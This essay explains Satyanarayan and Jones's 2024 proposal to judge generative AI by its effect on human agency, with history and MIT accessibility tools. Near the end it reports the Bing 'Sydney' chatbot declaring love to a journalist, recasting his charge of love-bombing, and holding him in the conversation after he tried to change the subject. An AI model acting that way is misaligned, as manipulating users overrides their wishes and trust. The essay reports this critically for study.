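# "Intelligence as Agency": Satyanarayan and Jones on judging generative AI by what it does for human agency

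## Before the paper: imitation, augmentation and MIT's 2023 call

*Intelligence as Agency* (2024) is a paper about what should count as success for an AI system. Arvind Satyanarayan, a computer scientist, and Graham M. Jones, a linguistic anthropologist, wrote it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They focus on generative AI, systems that produce text, images, code or other content in response to a request. The best known are chatbots such as ChatGPT, which run on large language models that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Satyanarayan and Jones propose judging generative AI by its effect on human agency, a person's capacity to act meaningfully on the world. The two most familiar ways of judging a machine, the Turing test and the benchmark, compare it with people instead.

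The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the Turing test in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer, both out of sight, and tries to tell which is which. If the judge cannot tell, the computer passes. Turing offered the test in place of a definition of intelligence, and many people, though never everyone, once accepted it as a reasonable definition, according to Quillette's *Terminators and Parrots* (2025).

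A benchmark uses a marking scheme instead of a judge. Researchers give each AI system the same set of tasks and compare how many it gets right, often alongside human results. Some of the tasks come from exams written for people. The essay *How AI Sets Limits for Human Aspiration* mentions law and graduate school admission tests and advanced placement exams, and objects that institutions are dropping these same tests as poor measures of human capacity. The habit of ranking is older than computers. Western University's *Is Generative Artificial Intelligence Intelligent?* points out that people mostly use the word "intelligence" to compare humans with other humans or with animals.

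Anyone with the tasks can repeat a benchmark, and the scores show whether a new model does more than the old one. But neither a benchmark nor the Turing test measures how a system affects the people who later work with it. A model that does well on a law exam might help them get more done and understand more, or it might leave them with less to decide.

### Computers as partners in thought

The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wanted computers to make people better at thinking, a rival measure of success almost as old as Turing's. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) proposed a close partnership in which people set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, while computers do the routine work between decisions. Licklider contrasted this with semi-automatic systems, in which human operators mostly do whatever the engineers failed to automate.

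In the spring and summer of 1957, Licklider tracked his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. Once he spent several hours putting six sets of experimental results into comparable form, then needed only a few seconds to see what they showed. He admitted that a sample of one was inadequate. He also noticed that his choice of what to attempt had depended more on clerical feasibility than on intellectual ability. This observation comes closest to the later concern with agency, because it means that the lack of a good tool had narrowed his choices as well as slowing him down.

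Licklider did not expect the partnership to last for ever. He conceded that machines might in time outdo the human brain at most of its functions, and he defended symbiosis as the best arrangement until then. An Air Force study group's forecast left about 15 years for it, though he said it might be 10 or 500. He wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". His case rests largely on the claim that a person with a computer thinks more effectively than a person without one, so it no longer holds once the computer thinks better alone. Anyone who still wants to judge computers by what they do for human agency after that point needs a reason other than performance.

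In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, defined his aim as "increasing the capability of a man to approach a complex problem situation", understand it to suit his needs, and find solutions. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963), he counted both faster and better comprehension among the gains. This aim is usually called intelligence augmentation, the use of computers to strengthen human thinking instead of replacing it.

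Engelbart reasoned that people affect the world only through limited motor channels and learn about it only through limited senses. He therefore started with how people achieve their present effectiveness and looked there for possible improvements. On this view, the measure of a computer is what its user can now understand and solve, so testing the computer alone would show very little.

### Doing it yourself or handing it over

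By the 1990s, researchers in human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers and designs systems for them, disagreed about what form such help should take. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory debated the question at two conferences in early 1997, and *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts.

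Shneiderman argued for direct manipulation, a term he had coined in 1982 for interfaces in which people act on visible objects and see the result at once. He wanted people to select by pointing, work in small, reversible steps, and see a response on the screen within a tenth of a second. One of his examples plotted the ages of 4,700 young offenders in Maryland against the number of days officials took to decide on a treatment plan for each. When unexpected lines appeared on the plot, his team suspected a bug, but clicking on the points showed that the cases came from drug raids in one county on one day, all for narcotics possession. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program software to anticipate everything people notice this way.

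Maes argued for delegation, which means handing a task, or the choices within it, to a system that acts for the user. Her software agents learned a user's interests, ran while the user did other things and took some initiative. In Kasbah, an experimental marketplace at MIT, a student could tell an agent to sell a second-hand CD within two months, ask $12 at first, go no lower than $9 and hold out until near the deadline. The agent then negotiated the sale. Maes argued that people would need such help because the World Wide Web was vast, unstructured and always changing, most of its users had no training, and no one could keep adding sliders and buttons. She partly accepted the criticism that agents make their users dumb. Someone who never repairs a car never learns how to, she said, but this does no harm as long as a mechanic is always on call.

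The two agreed more than the framing of their debate suggested. Maes called agents a complement to well-designed interfaces, and held that users must be able to understand an agent and to bypass it. Shneiderman accepted adaptive algorithms beneath a predictable surface, as in a car engine that adjusts itself while the driver simply steps on the gas. But he still objected to talk of "intelligent, autonomous agents", because he thought it encourages people to blame the computer for failures that programmers or operators cause. Maes agreed that people should answer for the agents they use, but thought the same was true of other software. Her agents dealt with things like web pages and films, where mistakes do little harm. She chose such tasks deliberately because she doubted that agents would always get things right.

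Both speakers also tended to blur being in control with feeling in control. Shneiderman said that users want "to have the feeling they did the job", and Maes said that they "must never feel out of control". But perceived agency, how capable of acting people feel, can differ from what they can actually do, and neither speaker offered a way to tell when it does. Shneiderman came closest, by calling for studies of real users on realistic tasks that would put performance ahead of satisfaction.

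Two years later, in 1999, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research tried to turn the choice between the two approaches into a calculation. His paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* set out twelve principles for systems in which either the person or the program may take the next step. Among other things, he advised designers to allow for uncertainty about what the user wants, let the user start and stop the automation easily, limit the harm from wrong guesses, and prefer a program that does less but does it correctly. His example was LookOut, an add-on to Microsoft's email and calendar software that analysed the message on the screen and estimated the probability that the reader would want to schedule something. At a low probability it did nothing, at a middling one it asked the reader, and at a high one it opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment for the reader to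 correct. When it could not identify a day, it displayed the likely week.

The rule for acting comes from decision theory. Let p be the probability that the user wants the help. Let b be the benefit of acting when the user does want it, and c the cost of acting when the user does not, each measured against doing nothing. Acting has the higher expected value when p × b is greater than (1 − p) × c, which puts the threshold at

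p* = c / (b + c).

If unwanted help does as much harm as wanted help does good, the program should act whenever p is above one half. If it does three times as much harm, p has to be above three quarters. (Horvitz writes the rule with four utilities, one for each combination of the program acting or not and the user wanting help or not; b and c are differences between them.) Unlike a Turing test or an exam score, the formula ties automation to the user's interests. But someone has to supply the values, and the rule applies to one action at a time. The slow loss of skill that Maes conceded would count only if a designer thought to include it in c.

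Jeffrey Heer, who had been Satyanarayan's doctoral adviser, took up the same problem for newer AI techniques. In his 2019 talk *Agency + Automation*, Heer complained that the long-standing focus on full automation neglects a promising alternative, using computers to enrich people's intellectual work, and that enthusiasts overlook the human labour behind supposedly automated services. He discussed systems for cleaning up data, exploring it in charts and translating between languages, all of which use a design idea he called shared representations. As the researcher Andy Matuschak explains in his notes, the person and the machine work with the same set of possible actions. Either can create an action, the person can freely adapt it, and the machine can interpret what the person did. A suggested translation would then arrive as words that the translator can keep, change or delete, so the translator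 would delegate the work in small pieces and could manipulate each one directly.

### Two authors and a call for papers

Satyanarayan had finished his doctorate with Heer by the time of that talk. Their first project together, according to the MIT News profile *A human-centered approach to data visualization*, was a drag-and-drop tool that let journalists build interactive charts in newsrooms that could not afford a data department. At MIT he leads the Visualization Group, which develops programming languages and authoring tools for charts, makes charts that blind readers can explore for themselves, and studies the role of charts in society. The profile, which appeared after the 2024 paper, presents human agency as the purpose of all this work.

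Jones, by contrast, came from linguistic anthropology. *Toward Cultural Interpretability* (Jones, Satran and Satyanarayan, 2024) describes linguistic anthropologists as interpreting the cultural basis of human language use. Someone with that training is likely to ask what people are doing with words in a particular setting, and fluent output from a machine does not answer that question.

Satyanarayan and Jones had already worked together on a 2021 study, with Crystal Lee and other colleagues, of how coronavirus sceptics used charts. Opponents of mask rules made conventional and often competent charts from official figures and used them to argue against public-health advice. MIT News quotes Satyanarayan making the related point that charts can spread misunderstanding when they lose their context on social media, even if they aren't badly designed. The sceptics' case is awkward for anyone who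 wants to judge technology by agency, because the charts plainly increased what these people could do, but whether that was a success depends on how they used that ability.

The 2024 paper responded to a call that MIT's president, Sally Kornbluth, and provost, Cynthia Barnhart, issued on 13 July 2023. They invited faculty to write "impact papers" on generative AI, with roadmaps, policy recommendations and calls for action. Their *Call for proposals* (2023) asked for a one-page abstract by mid-August and offered between $50,000 and $100,000 for a ten-page paper. They received 75 proposals and funded 27, at $50,000 to $70,000 each, according to MIT News' *MIT scholars awarded seed grants to probe the social implications*. Three members of a 19-person faculty committee first reviewed each submission, and four professors made the final recommendations.

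Jones and Satyanarayan's proposal was titled "Defining Agency for the Era of Generative AI". The published paper's subtitle is about "evaluating" whether generative AI empowers or constrains human action. This is more ambitious than defining agency, because an evaluation needs some way of telling empowerment from constraint. Others at MIT were thinking along similar lines. Another funded proposal, from a group that included the economist Daron Acemoglu, was titled "From Automation to Augmentation" and dealt with engineering design and manufacturing.

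Kornbluth released the first round of papers on 28 March 2024, through the MIT Press's open publishing service. MIT Libraries' *News from MIT Press* (2024) lists the collection as *An MIT Exploration of Generative AI*. Brown, in *Accelerated research about generative AI from MIT Sloan*, counts 25 papers and describes them all as works in progress. Kornbluth (2024) wrote in her letter in *AI Impact Papers* that selected MIT experts had read the preprints but that none had yet gone through formal peer review. She called the early release an unusual step, taken because the field was moving so quickly. The committee had chosen the project based on a one-page abstract, and the only readers known to have checked the finished text before its release were colleagues at MIT.

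## The argument of 2024: judge AI by what people can do with it

Satyanarayan and Jones made their case in a March 2024 paper. Satyanarayan restated it alone that year in a recorded talk and in a three-page October paper for UIST, a conference on user interfaces. This account draws on the talk and on a summary of the March paper in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), which uses the March paper's terms to study conversations with a chatbot.

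### What imitation and test scores leave out

In the talk, Satyanarayan said that when his group saw one of the new models, they wondered whether it had put them out of a job. Once the novelty wore off, they had what he called a deeper question, which was whether they had just seen AI do a good job of helping users accomplish their tasks. An expert can answer the first question by comparing the model's output with her own, but answering the second requires watching a person try to get something done with the model.

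Satyanarayan complained that "we're still operating under the paradigm of the Turing test." Developers report benchmark scores far more often than imitation games, so the "paradigm" has to cover both. The people who write an ordinary benchmark choose the goal and decide what counts as a right answer in advance, so the score cannot measure whether a system leaves such decisions to its user or takes them over.

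An example from Satyanarayan's own field makes the gap easier to see. Software can describe a chart in a caption for a blind reader, and the caption may be accurate, fluent and as good as an expert's. "What if they had a different question about the data?" he asked in an interview with MIT News. A sighted reader would look at the chart again. The blind reader has only what the caption's author thought worth mentioning, and polishing the caption does not help. (A chatbot that takes follow-up questions would help, provided the reader already suspects that there is something to ask about.)

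### Composing and interpreting

According to Yun and colleagues, Satyanarayan and Jones divide agency into two kinds of work. In compositional work, a person formulates goals and plans actions to achieve them. In interpretive work, the person judges whether those actions match the intention and bring the goals closer. Satyanarayan drew the same distinction more plainly in his talk, saying that people assess their agency by "comparing different kinds of operations" in pursuit of an action, and then by interpreting the action's effect in the world.

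The published quotation has "comparing," but he may have said "composing," which would fit the paper's term better. The difference matters for design because picking one of three drafts only requires comparing them, while composing means putting together a course of action that might not have been on the list.

The definition comes from linguistic anthropology, Jones's field. Anthropologists often cite Laura Ahearn's short version, which defines agency as "the socioculturally mediated capacity to act". "Mediated" means that what people can do always depends on their language, tools, institutions and neighbours. There is therefore no unaided individual to use as a baseline, and using a spelling checker does not automatically make someone less of an agent than a person writing with a pencil.

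Duranti's *Performance and Encoding of Agency in Historical-Natural Languages*, an early version of a chapter that Satyanarayan's conference paper cites, defines agency by three conditions: agents have some control over their own behaviour, their actions affect others and sometimes themselves, and other people evaluate those actions. Duranti refused to require conscious planning because that would exclude institutions, which have no consciousness but still make a difference to people's lives, and would misdescribe the routine way people monitor most of what they do. This is hard to reconcile with an account of agency built on strategic goals and means-ends calculation. Much of a practised writer's skill is habit, and a test based only on deliberate choices would miss the loss of that habit.

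The part about evaluation involves an audience, which can misjudge how much someone can do. In Samoa, Duranti observed, people entering a house usually do not greet the children, and this can extend to an unmarried woman in her thirties, whom people still call a girl. White middle-class Americans tend to greet even newborn babies, who can do no more than Samoan newborns. Duranti argues that the Samoan custom treats children's agency as weak or borrowed from others, while the American one credits children with more agency than they are capable of. Anyone who evaluates a tool by how capable its users seem, to themselves or to onlookers, could likewise underestimate or overestimate what those users can do.

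The most elaborate of the anthropological sources is a theory by Paul Kockelman, which Kockelman, Agha and colleagues (2007), in *Agency*, published along with replies from other scholars, Ahearn and Duranti among them. Kockelman started from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, for whom a sign stands for an object and produces an interpretant, roughly the response it gets. What Kockelman calls residential agency is closest to power and choice. It is the degree to which a person can

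- control a sign, by deciding for instance whether and when it appears;
- compose the relation between sign and object, by deciding what will stand for what;
- commit to an interpretant, by anticipating the response and having something at stake in it.

Representational agency is closer to knowledge. In one of the replies, Enfield (2007) described it as how far people can determine what they want to talk about, what they want to say about it and what they want to conclude. Kockelman's verb "compose" and his noun "interpretant" are closely related to the two kinds of work in the 2024 paper.

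Kockelman concluded that agency has several dimensions, comes in degrees and spreads across more than one party. That is probably true, and it makes evaluation difficult. A tool might increase a person's control while reducing what she understands, and the theory provides no way to weigh one against the other, so whether the tool increased her agency may have no single answer. The anthropologist Robert Layton, replying in the same issue, found the whole classification unhelpful. Enfield welcomed it but stressed how little freedom speakers have. He pointed out that a speaker can make up a word, but listeners will not understand it unless she surrounds it with familiar ones. The rules that restrict speakers also make them understandable. So a single feature of a tool can sometimes both empower and constrain its user, although the 2024 paper's subtitle presents the two as alternatives, "empower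 or constrain".

Anthropologists have not settled on one account of agency either. The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology links their differing accounts to different theoretical positions. Satyanarayan and Jones used one workable account among several that have long been disputed.

### In what sense is intelligence agency?

The claim in the title "Intelligence as Agency" fails if it means that intelligence consists of agency. A wheelchair ramp greatly increases what some people can do, but nobody thinks it is intelligent. A chess program that only plays against itself helps no one, but it still plays very good chess.

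The title makes better sense as a proposal about what to evaluate, which the subtitle also suggests. On this reading, we would judge an AI system by what people become able to do with it, so the agency in question is theirs. The philosopher Luciano Floridi makes a similar-sounding claim about the agency of the machine itself. Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent* announces a lecture in which he calls AI a radically new kind of agency, able to solve problems and shape outcomes without understanding anything. A system could have a great deal of agency in this sense and still leave its user with very little of the kind that Satyanarayan and Jones care about.

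But if the proposal is about evaluation, a critic can say that it has changed the subject. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports the case for asking directly whether machines are intelligent. Proponents say of other people's intelligence that "we infer it from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving", that the same standard should apply to machines, and that current models meet it. They also argue that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. The argument from agency does not refute this, since a model could be as intelligent as they say and still make its users more helpless.

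One reply is that the word "intelligence" was never neutral. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, in *Unsocial Intelligence*, found that definitions of artificial general intelligence rest on incompatible values and assumptions. The essay *How AI Sets Limits for Human Aspiration* argues that people are already redefining intelligence as whatever tasks an AI can do, which forces everything else into the technology's terms. If so, Satyanarayan and Jones are joining an existing dispute over what the word means. But other people's self-serving redefinitions are a poor reason to accept another one. It seems better to concede that the proposal changes the subject, from what machines can do to what they do for people, and to judge it by whether the new subject deserves the attention.

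The agency test deserves considerable weight, but it cannot replace measures of performance. A hospital considering a diagnostic system needs to know how often the system is wrong before asking how it affects doctors' agency. The test adds a reason for partnership between people and machines that does not depend on performance, which Licklider's case lacked. If what matters is that people can set their own aims and act on them, a machine's better results are not decisive. This argument rests on a moral premise, that it is important for people to decide things themselves even where they would decide somewhat worse. Anthropology cannot establish that premise, because describing agency does not show how much of it people ought to have.

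Agency is also different from usefulness, because a tool can complete a task while its user loses track of the task's purpose. Satyanarayan comes close to equating the two in his talk's question about helping users accomplish their tasks.

### One letter, two interfaces

Suppose, for example, that a tenant's boiler has been broken for two weeks. She asks a chatbot for a letter to her landlord, and it writes one that demands a repair within seven days and says she will withhold her rent otherwise. She sends it. In Kockelman's terms, she controlled the sign, since she decided whether and when to send the letter. But she composed almost none of it, because the model came up with both the deadline and the threat. The landlord will hold her responsible for the threat, even if she didn't know that withholding rent can get a tenant evicted in many places. Kockelman analyses agency partly through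 flexibility and accountability, and here the model had most of the flexibility while she kept all of the accountability.

Now suppose the software lists possible goals for the letter, such as a quick repair, a rent reduction or a written record for any later dispute. The tenant chooses the rent reduction, which she had not thought of. The software then shows the draft in separate pieces, so that she can change or remove the deadline and the threat, with a note on how a landlord might react to each. She removes the threat. This takes her fifteen minutes instead of the one minute she spent with the chat box, and the letter is a little clumsier than the first. It is still the better letter if we judge by whether the tenant set the goal, chose the means and could foresee the landlord's reply.

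The second interface also has problems, because someone else wrote its menu and a menu directs attention. Enfield mentions an experiment in which Tomlin (1997) manipulated where speakers looked and fully controlled whether they described a scene actively ("The red fish ate the blue one") or passively. If directing people's eyes can determine their grammar, a list of three suggested aims can surely influence which one a tenant adopts, and she may feel that the choice was entirely hers. A tenant who reads English with difficulty may also give up halfway, and the finished letter would be more useful to her. The chat box user, for her part, could have asked what her options were, and a good model would have told her. The important difference is whether an interface shows people their options or provides them only on request.

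Satyanarayan and Jones seem to accept that a person can hand over some control. Yun and colleagues credit them with the idea of a "shifting line of control", a boundary that moves during the work as person and machine take on different roles. Satyanarayan's April 2024 lecture in San Diego had a similar theme. It was announced in UC San Diego Design Lab's *AI and the New Information Age* (2024) as an account of the balance between automation and augmentation. So Satyanarayan and Jones can accept a system that writes whole paragraphs, but by their test it would be at fault if it moved the line without the person noticing or gave her no way to move it back.

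Satyanarayan's laboratory, the MIT Visualization Group, describes its aim with a slightly different emphasis, asking how computation can amplify "our cognition and creativity, while respecting our agency". Here agency is a limit on how designers pursue other goals, whereas in the 2024 title it is the goal. A designer who treats agency as a limit could stop once the tenant has an "edit" button, but one who treats it as the goal would have to ask whether the tenant can do more than before.

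### When handing work over adds to agency

Perhaps the tenant would rather have the boiler fixed and spend the evening with her children than spend fifteen minutes with a clever interface. The case for delegation that Maes made in the 1990s is stronger now that software can do more. Chai and Railton (2026) write that being able to act can give AI systems and their users capacities that passive systems lack. If an agent writes to the landlord, follows up and books the plumber, the tenant has a working boiler and a free evening. A good test would not count this as a loss because she typed nothing.

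The two-part definition can handle the case, at least on one reading. Choosing to delegate is compositional work, since she had a goal and picked a means to it. She can do the interpretive work too, by turning on the hot tap. But in their summary, Yun and colleagues also class carrying out a plan as compositional, because performing an act implements the plan, and this raises a difficulty. If carrying out the plan counts for its own sake, every delegated chore reduces the user's share of the work, and she must make up for it elsewhere. If it counts only as a means, she can hand over all of it without losing any agency. The narrower reading, on which the person needs to keep the goals and the judgement but not the labour, is more plausible and closer to how people treat chores.

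In *Parasitic or Symbiotic?*, a "vision" paper for the same UIST conference, Mackay (2024) framed the requirement as letting users choose their level of agency, from delegation to full control. The phrasing is a little odd, because someone who can take the work back at any time has not given up much agency by delegating it. Mackay also wanted designers to assess effects over the short, medium and long term. Over the long term, users may lose the ability to take work back without noticing. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed daily chatbot users, some of whom were glad of the time they saved but feared becoming less able themselves.

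Whether delegation adds to agency also depends on whether the person can judge the result. Anyone can tell whether there is hot water, but it is much harder to tell what an AI agent overlooked in a large data set. In *What We Leave Behind*, Elmqvist (2026) grants for the sake of argument that agents will deliver better findings with less effort, but doubts that this gain can come without a downside. An analyst who delegates the search for patterns is in much the same position as the blind reader with a caption. The answer may be right, but she cannot see which questions it leaves out. On Satyanarayan and Jones's account, she has lost interpretive work, and a more accurate agent makes up for this only if it also leaves her a way to explore the data herself.

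### Whose agency counts

The landlord can use the same software. Suppose he owns two hundred flats and wants to raise the rents. The interface shows him several aims and wordings, with a note on how tenants might react to each, and he picks the wording least likely to provoke a challenge. He has set his goal, chosen his means and foreseen the effect, so this is a success by the test that favoured the second letter, but his tenants are worse off. The coronavirus sceptics with their well-made charts posed the same problem. It is a common one, because letters, charts and arguments usually aim to get somebody else to do something.

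The definition contains no rule for such conflicts. It refers to a person's own goals and whether that person's actions advance them. Duranti includes effects on other people, but as part of what makes someone an agent, without suggesting that an agent should avoid them. Kockelman's account goes further because it treats agency as distributed. An evaluator could use it to follow one piece of software through everyone it affects and record that the landlord gained some choice, the tenants lost some, and the company that wrote the menu gained influence over both. This record would be far more informative than a report on satisfied users.

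It would still not settle whether to build the thing. Adding up the gains and losses requires deciding how much each one counts, and some should probably count for nothing, such as the agency a fraudster loses when his messages no longer get through. Satyanarayan's work for blind readers suggests one possible rule, which is to put the people who can currently do least first. That rule would favour the tenants, but it is a principle of justice and needs its own defence. So does a rule that counts only the user, although designers can more easily adopt that one without noticing, because the user is the person they invite into the laboratory.

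## From argument to design, 2024 to 2026

Satyanarayan's group was designing for agency before he and Jones wrote about generative AI. Much of this work concerns charts for blind people who use a screen reader, software that reads the screen aloud. In *Rich Screen Reader Experiences for Accessible Data Visualization*, Zong, Lee, Lundgard and colleagues (2022) proposed turning the chart into a structure that readers explore with the keyboard, rather than offering only a fixed caption.

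The structure is a tree, and an open-source program called Olli builds it from a chart on a web page. Jones, Pedraza Pineros and colleagues (2023), in *Customization is Key*, explain it with a scatterplot of penguins. (This Jones is Shuli Jones, then a student in the group, not Graham Jones.) The top of the tree is a summary stating that the chart compares body mass with flipper length. The down arrow leads to the axes and the legend. Pressing it again on the flipper axis opens a row of ten-millimetre intervals. The first, from 170 to 180 millimetres, contains 8 penguins, and the right arrow moves to the next, which contains 69. Pressing the down arrow again opens a table with a row for each of those 69 birds, including its species. The up arrow goes back a level, and the x and y keys jump straight to the axes.

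A reader who wonders whether the heaviest penguins all belong to one species can find out this way, even if no caption writer thought of the question. Olli fills fixed templates with values from the data instead of using a language model, so it can't make up a trend.

In the 2022 study, 13 blind and visually impaired readers tried some of the prototypes. Zong, Lee, Lundgard and colleagues concluded that the designs helped readers picture the data spatially, attend to what interested them, and "experience control and agency". The last finding concerns perceived agency, but the readers could also explore the chart themselves, which a caption does not allow. Someone else had still designed the chart, though. Olli takes its branches from the chart's axes and legend, so readers cannot explore a comparison that the designer left out.

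### Choosing what to hear

Screen reader users have to wait to hear the end of a line that a sighted reader could glance at. Shuli Jones and colleagues therefore split Olli's descriptions into "tokens" that each carry one piece of information, such as the name of an axis, the reader's position in the tree or an average. Users can switch a token on or off, shorten it or move it earlier in the description. They can make lasting changes in a settings menu and temporary ones in a command box, such as having a single token spoken on the spot.

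Thirteen blind and low-vision people tried both tools in 90-minute video interviews. They had to find which line on a chart contained the extreme values and describe the trend of a single line. One of them said that blind users often feel "at the mercy" of the people who design their software. Another moved the averages from the end of a long description to the front and said, "I didn't hear those averages before," although the software had been reading them out all along. He had access to the information but could not make much use of it, and a checklist of features would not show that difference.

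But customization also caused trouble. Some participants turned off the summaries to move around faster, needed them again to describe a trend, and struggled to get them back. Only 11 per cent of the choices in the settings menu were configurations that users had made themselves, and the rest were presets. One participant said she was "very afraid" of making her own. Participants found it somewhat easier to get the information they wanted with the command box than with the menu, but they always tried the command box second, when they already had some practice. Several expected to do better with more time. A 90-minute session cannot show whether they would, or whether most people would bother to learn.

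### Making the chart yourself

*Umwelt* (Zong, Pedraza Pineros and colleagues, 2024) lets blind users create their own representations of data. Most earlier tools converted a visual chart into text or sound, so a blind author had to specify and check a chart she could not see. In *Umwelt*, she starts by choosing the data fields. The program then uses simple rules to propose a chart, a navigable text and a sonification, in which the pitch of a tone follows the values. She can edit the proposal or leave out any part of it.

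The three versions are linked. In the paper's example, an imaginary analyst called Lula listens to life expectancy data for one country after another and notices that South Africa's rises and then falls. When she finds South Africa in the text, the chart highlights it and the sound plays only that country's data. The text gives the peak as 61.89 years, in 1990.

Five blind or low-vision people, all proficient with screen readers, each spent two 90-minute sessions with the system. Ben Mustill-Rose, a software engineer, listened to a set of share prices and thought it had one value per year, until he learned otherwise from the text. Ken Perry got the chart he wanted from the program's default without knowing how to specify it. Dorene Cornwell wanted a chart the program had not proposed and had trouble translating her aim into settings. In the terms of the 2024 argument, she had formulated a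 goal but could not easily plan the actions to reach it. The ratings fit these accounts, with a median score for ease of learning, on a five-point scale, of 4 for exploring data and 3 for editing.

Five people are enough to reveal a difficulty like Cornwell's, but too few to show how common it is. They also valued the visual chart because it could help them work with colleagues. Mustill-Rose, who works only with sighted colleagues, wanted to "participate meaningfully in a discussion", and Amy Bower thought the highlighting would let a colleague see which data she was looking at. This supports the anthropologists' view that what people can do depends partly on those around them.

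### ChatGPT proposes the groups

None of these tools uses generative AI. They show what Satyanarayan's group means by agency, and most of the work on them came before the March 2024 paper. The group connected agency with generative AI in a demonstration during Satyanarayan's 2024 talk. His student Isabella Pedraza Pineros played a spoken description of penguin data, divided into groups that the team had generated "through calls to ChatGPT".

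Pedraza Pineros (2024), in *SAGE*, her master's thesis, describes what appears to be the same technique, as do Zong, Pedraza Pineros and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Scaffolding*. The program sends the model the whole dataset and asks for groups with a name, an explanation and a rule for membership. From data about cars, the model produced "Fuel Efficient Japanese Cars", with a sentence about Japanese engineering and consumer trends. Its rule was

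origin = Japan and miles per gallon ≥ 25.

Other groups divide a single field into meaningful ranges, such as low and high wheat yields, instead of equal steps. Olli then adds the groups to its tree.

The reader delegates the choice of what is worth noticing, the cut-offs and the background knowledge. She still has the rest of the tree and the data table, so she can ignore a group or check its members. This is a lot to delegate, because deciding what to look for is close to setting the goal. But the 15 blind and low-vision people in the study often had no good starting point. When they heard field names such as flipper length and body mass, some guessed that the data described fish, seals or dolphins, then learned from the groups that they were wrong. One participant, who had used chatbots that answer questions about charts, said that "sometimes you don't know what questions to ask". For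 such a reader, a suggestion can increase agency even though it directs her attention.

The membership rule is the best part of the design because it lets readers check some of the model's work. They can find out exactly which cars count as fuel-efficient, though the table doesn't show whether 25 miles per gallon is a sensible cut-off or whether the explanation is true. During development, the model included a reference to COVID-19 in a group drawn from unemployment figures for 2000 to 2010, and treated data with the field names "category" and "value" as data about consumer products. Zong and colleagues found no reliable automatic way to catch such errors.

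That leaves readers to do the checking. One participant asked how arbitrary the cut-off for a "gas guzzler" was, and another objected that manufacturers do not classify cars by engine size. Many said they would be more likely to consult other sources if the data mattered, for example at work. The published findings are themes from interviews and do not include a count of how often readers noticed a bad group. Pedraza Pineros calls the participants "experts in assessing agency", which is fair, since they have long experience of other people deciding what they get to know, but that experience does not give them the knowledge of cars that would help them spot a bad group.

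### Sharing control over time

Wendy Mackay wanted users to choose their level of agency, but a single setting may be too crude. With the groupings, a reader can let a model interpret the data while keeping full control of how she moves through it. In *Human-Computer Partnerships*, Mackay (2018) illustrated different partnerships with a taxi, which the driver controls; a motorcycle, which the user controls; and a horse, which shares control with the user. Olli's arrow keys resemble the motorcycle. The groupings are harder to place, because the reader chooses where to go but a model has already picked out the notable parts of the data.

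Mackay also wants designers to support "reciprocal co-adaptation", in which users learn from a system and adapt it to their purposes while the system learns from and affects them. This is in tension with her demand for user control, because if a system gradually changes what users want, it has partly caused their choice to delegate more. Studies lasting two or three hours cannot detect such a change.

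Mackay works in ex)situ, a research group at the French institute Inria and the Université Paris-Saclay. In *Human-Computer Partnerships* (2019), published on the group's website, she argues for a "computer-in-the-loop" that enhances human capabilities, instead of the usual "human-in-the-loop" whose input improves an algorithm. Her interest in the subject dates back to her MIT thesis, which drew on a five-month study of how people there customized their software. Satyanarayan began a year-long sabbatical with ex)situ on 1 September 2026, according to the MIT Visualization Group, and Inria awarded him an International Chair.

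### Judging a conversation

Satyanarayan and Graham Jones extended their argument in a different direction in *Toward Cultural Interpretability*, written with Shai Satran and published in *Big Data & Society* in 2025. They ask why people can hold a conversation with a chatbot at all. The linguist Noam Chomsky studied linguistic competence, a speaker's implicit knowledge of how a language is built, and found chatbots incompetent by that standard. Jones and colleagues instead draw on Dell Hymes, a linguistic anthropologist who proposed communicative competence about fifty years ago, meaning the ability to communicate in a way that suits the culture and the situation. They propose combining this approach with interpretability, the field that tries to explain why a model behaves as it does.

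Their example is a 2023 conversation between the journalist Kevin Roose and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, whose internal name was Sydney. English speakers usually soften a refusal with an apology or a reason, and the chatbot gave both when it refused to tell Roose its code name. Roose ignored many of the chatbot's questions without giving either. He also spent much of the conversation asking for secrets and offering friendship. The chatbot later asked "Can I tell you a secret?" and led up to declaring its love for him, though Roose thought the declaration came "out of nowhere". When he suspected it of "love-bombing", it echoed his sentence but replaced the accusation with a new term, "love-learning".

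This reading makes the declaration much less mysterious than calling it a hallucination does. But it explains the declaration after the fact and is based on one conversation in American English. Graham Jones and colleagues concede that their account of what prompted the declaration remains conjecture unless someone can inspect the model.

They also want to use the approach for evaluation. Common tests compare a model's output with a single set of English-centred target answers, or score its fluency. They suggest three further subjects for research:

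- Relativity concerns differences between languages and cultures. Some languages require speakers to mark how they know what they report. Speakers of Kaluli in Papua New Guinea like to talk at the same time, which a chat window with strict turns does not allow.
- Variation concerns the dialects and styles within a language. A chatbot that uses a minority's dialect might include its speakers or stereotype them.
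- Indexicality concerns what wording signals about a relationship, for instance whether two people are talking as friends or as strangers.

These are research directions, and turning them into scores would require someone to decide which response is appropriate for whom.

The 2025 paper cites the 2024 one for the idea that a model can help to make meaning without having intentions, and for the need to study how people use models after release. Both papers look at the exchange between person and machine instead of the output alone. But the later paper goes back to assessing the machine's competence, and conversational competence is closer to what Turing's judge looks for than to what the user gains. The paper calls such competence a "base-level measure" and warns that it can be used for manipulation. In the second half of the conversation, Roose tried to change the subject, failed and finally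 gave up. The chatbot showed considerable verbal skill there, but it failed the 2024 test because Roose's only remaining option was to leave.

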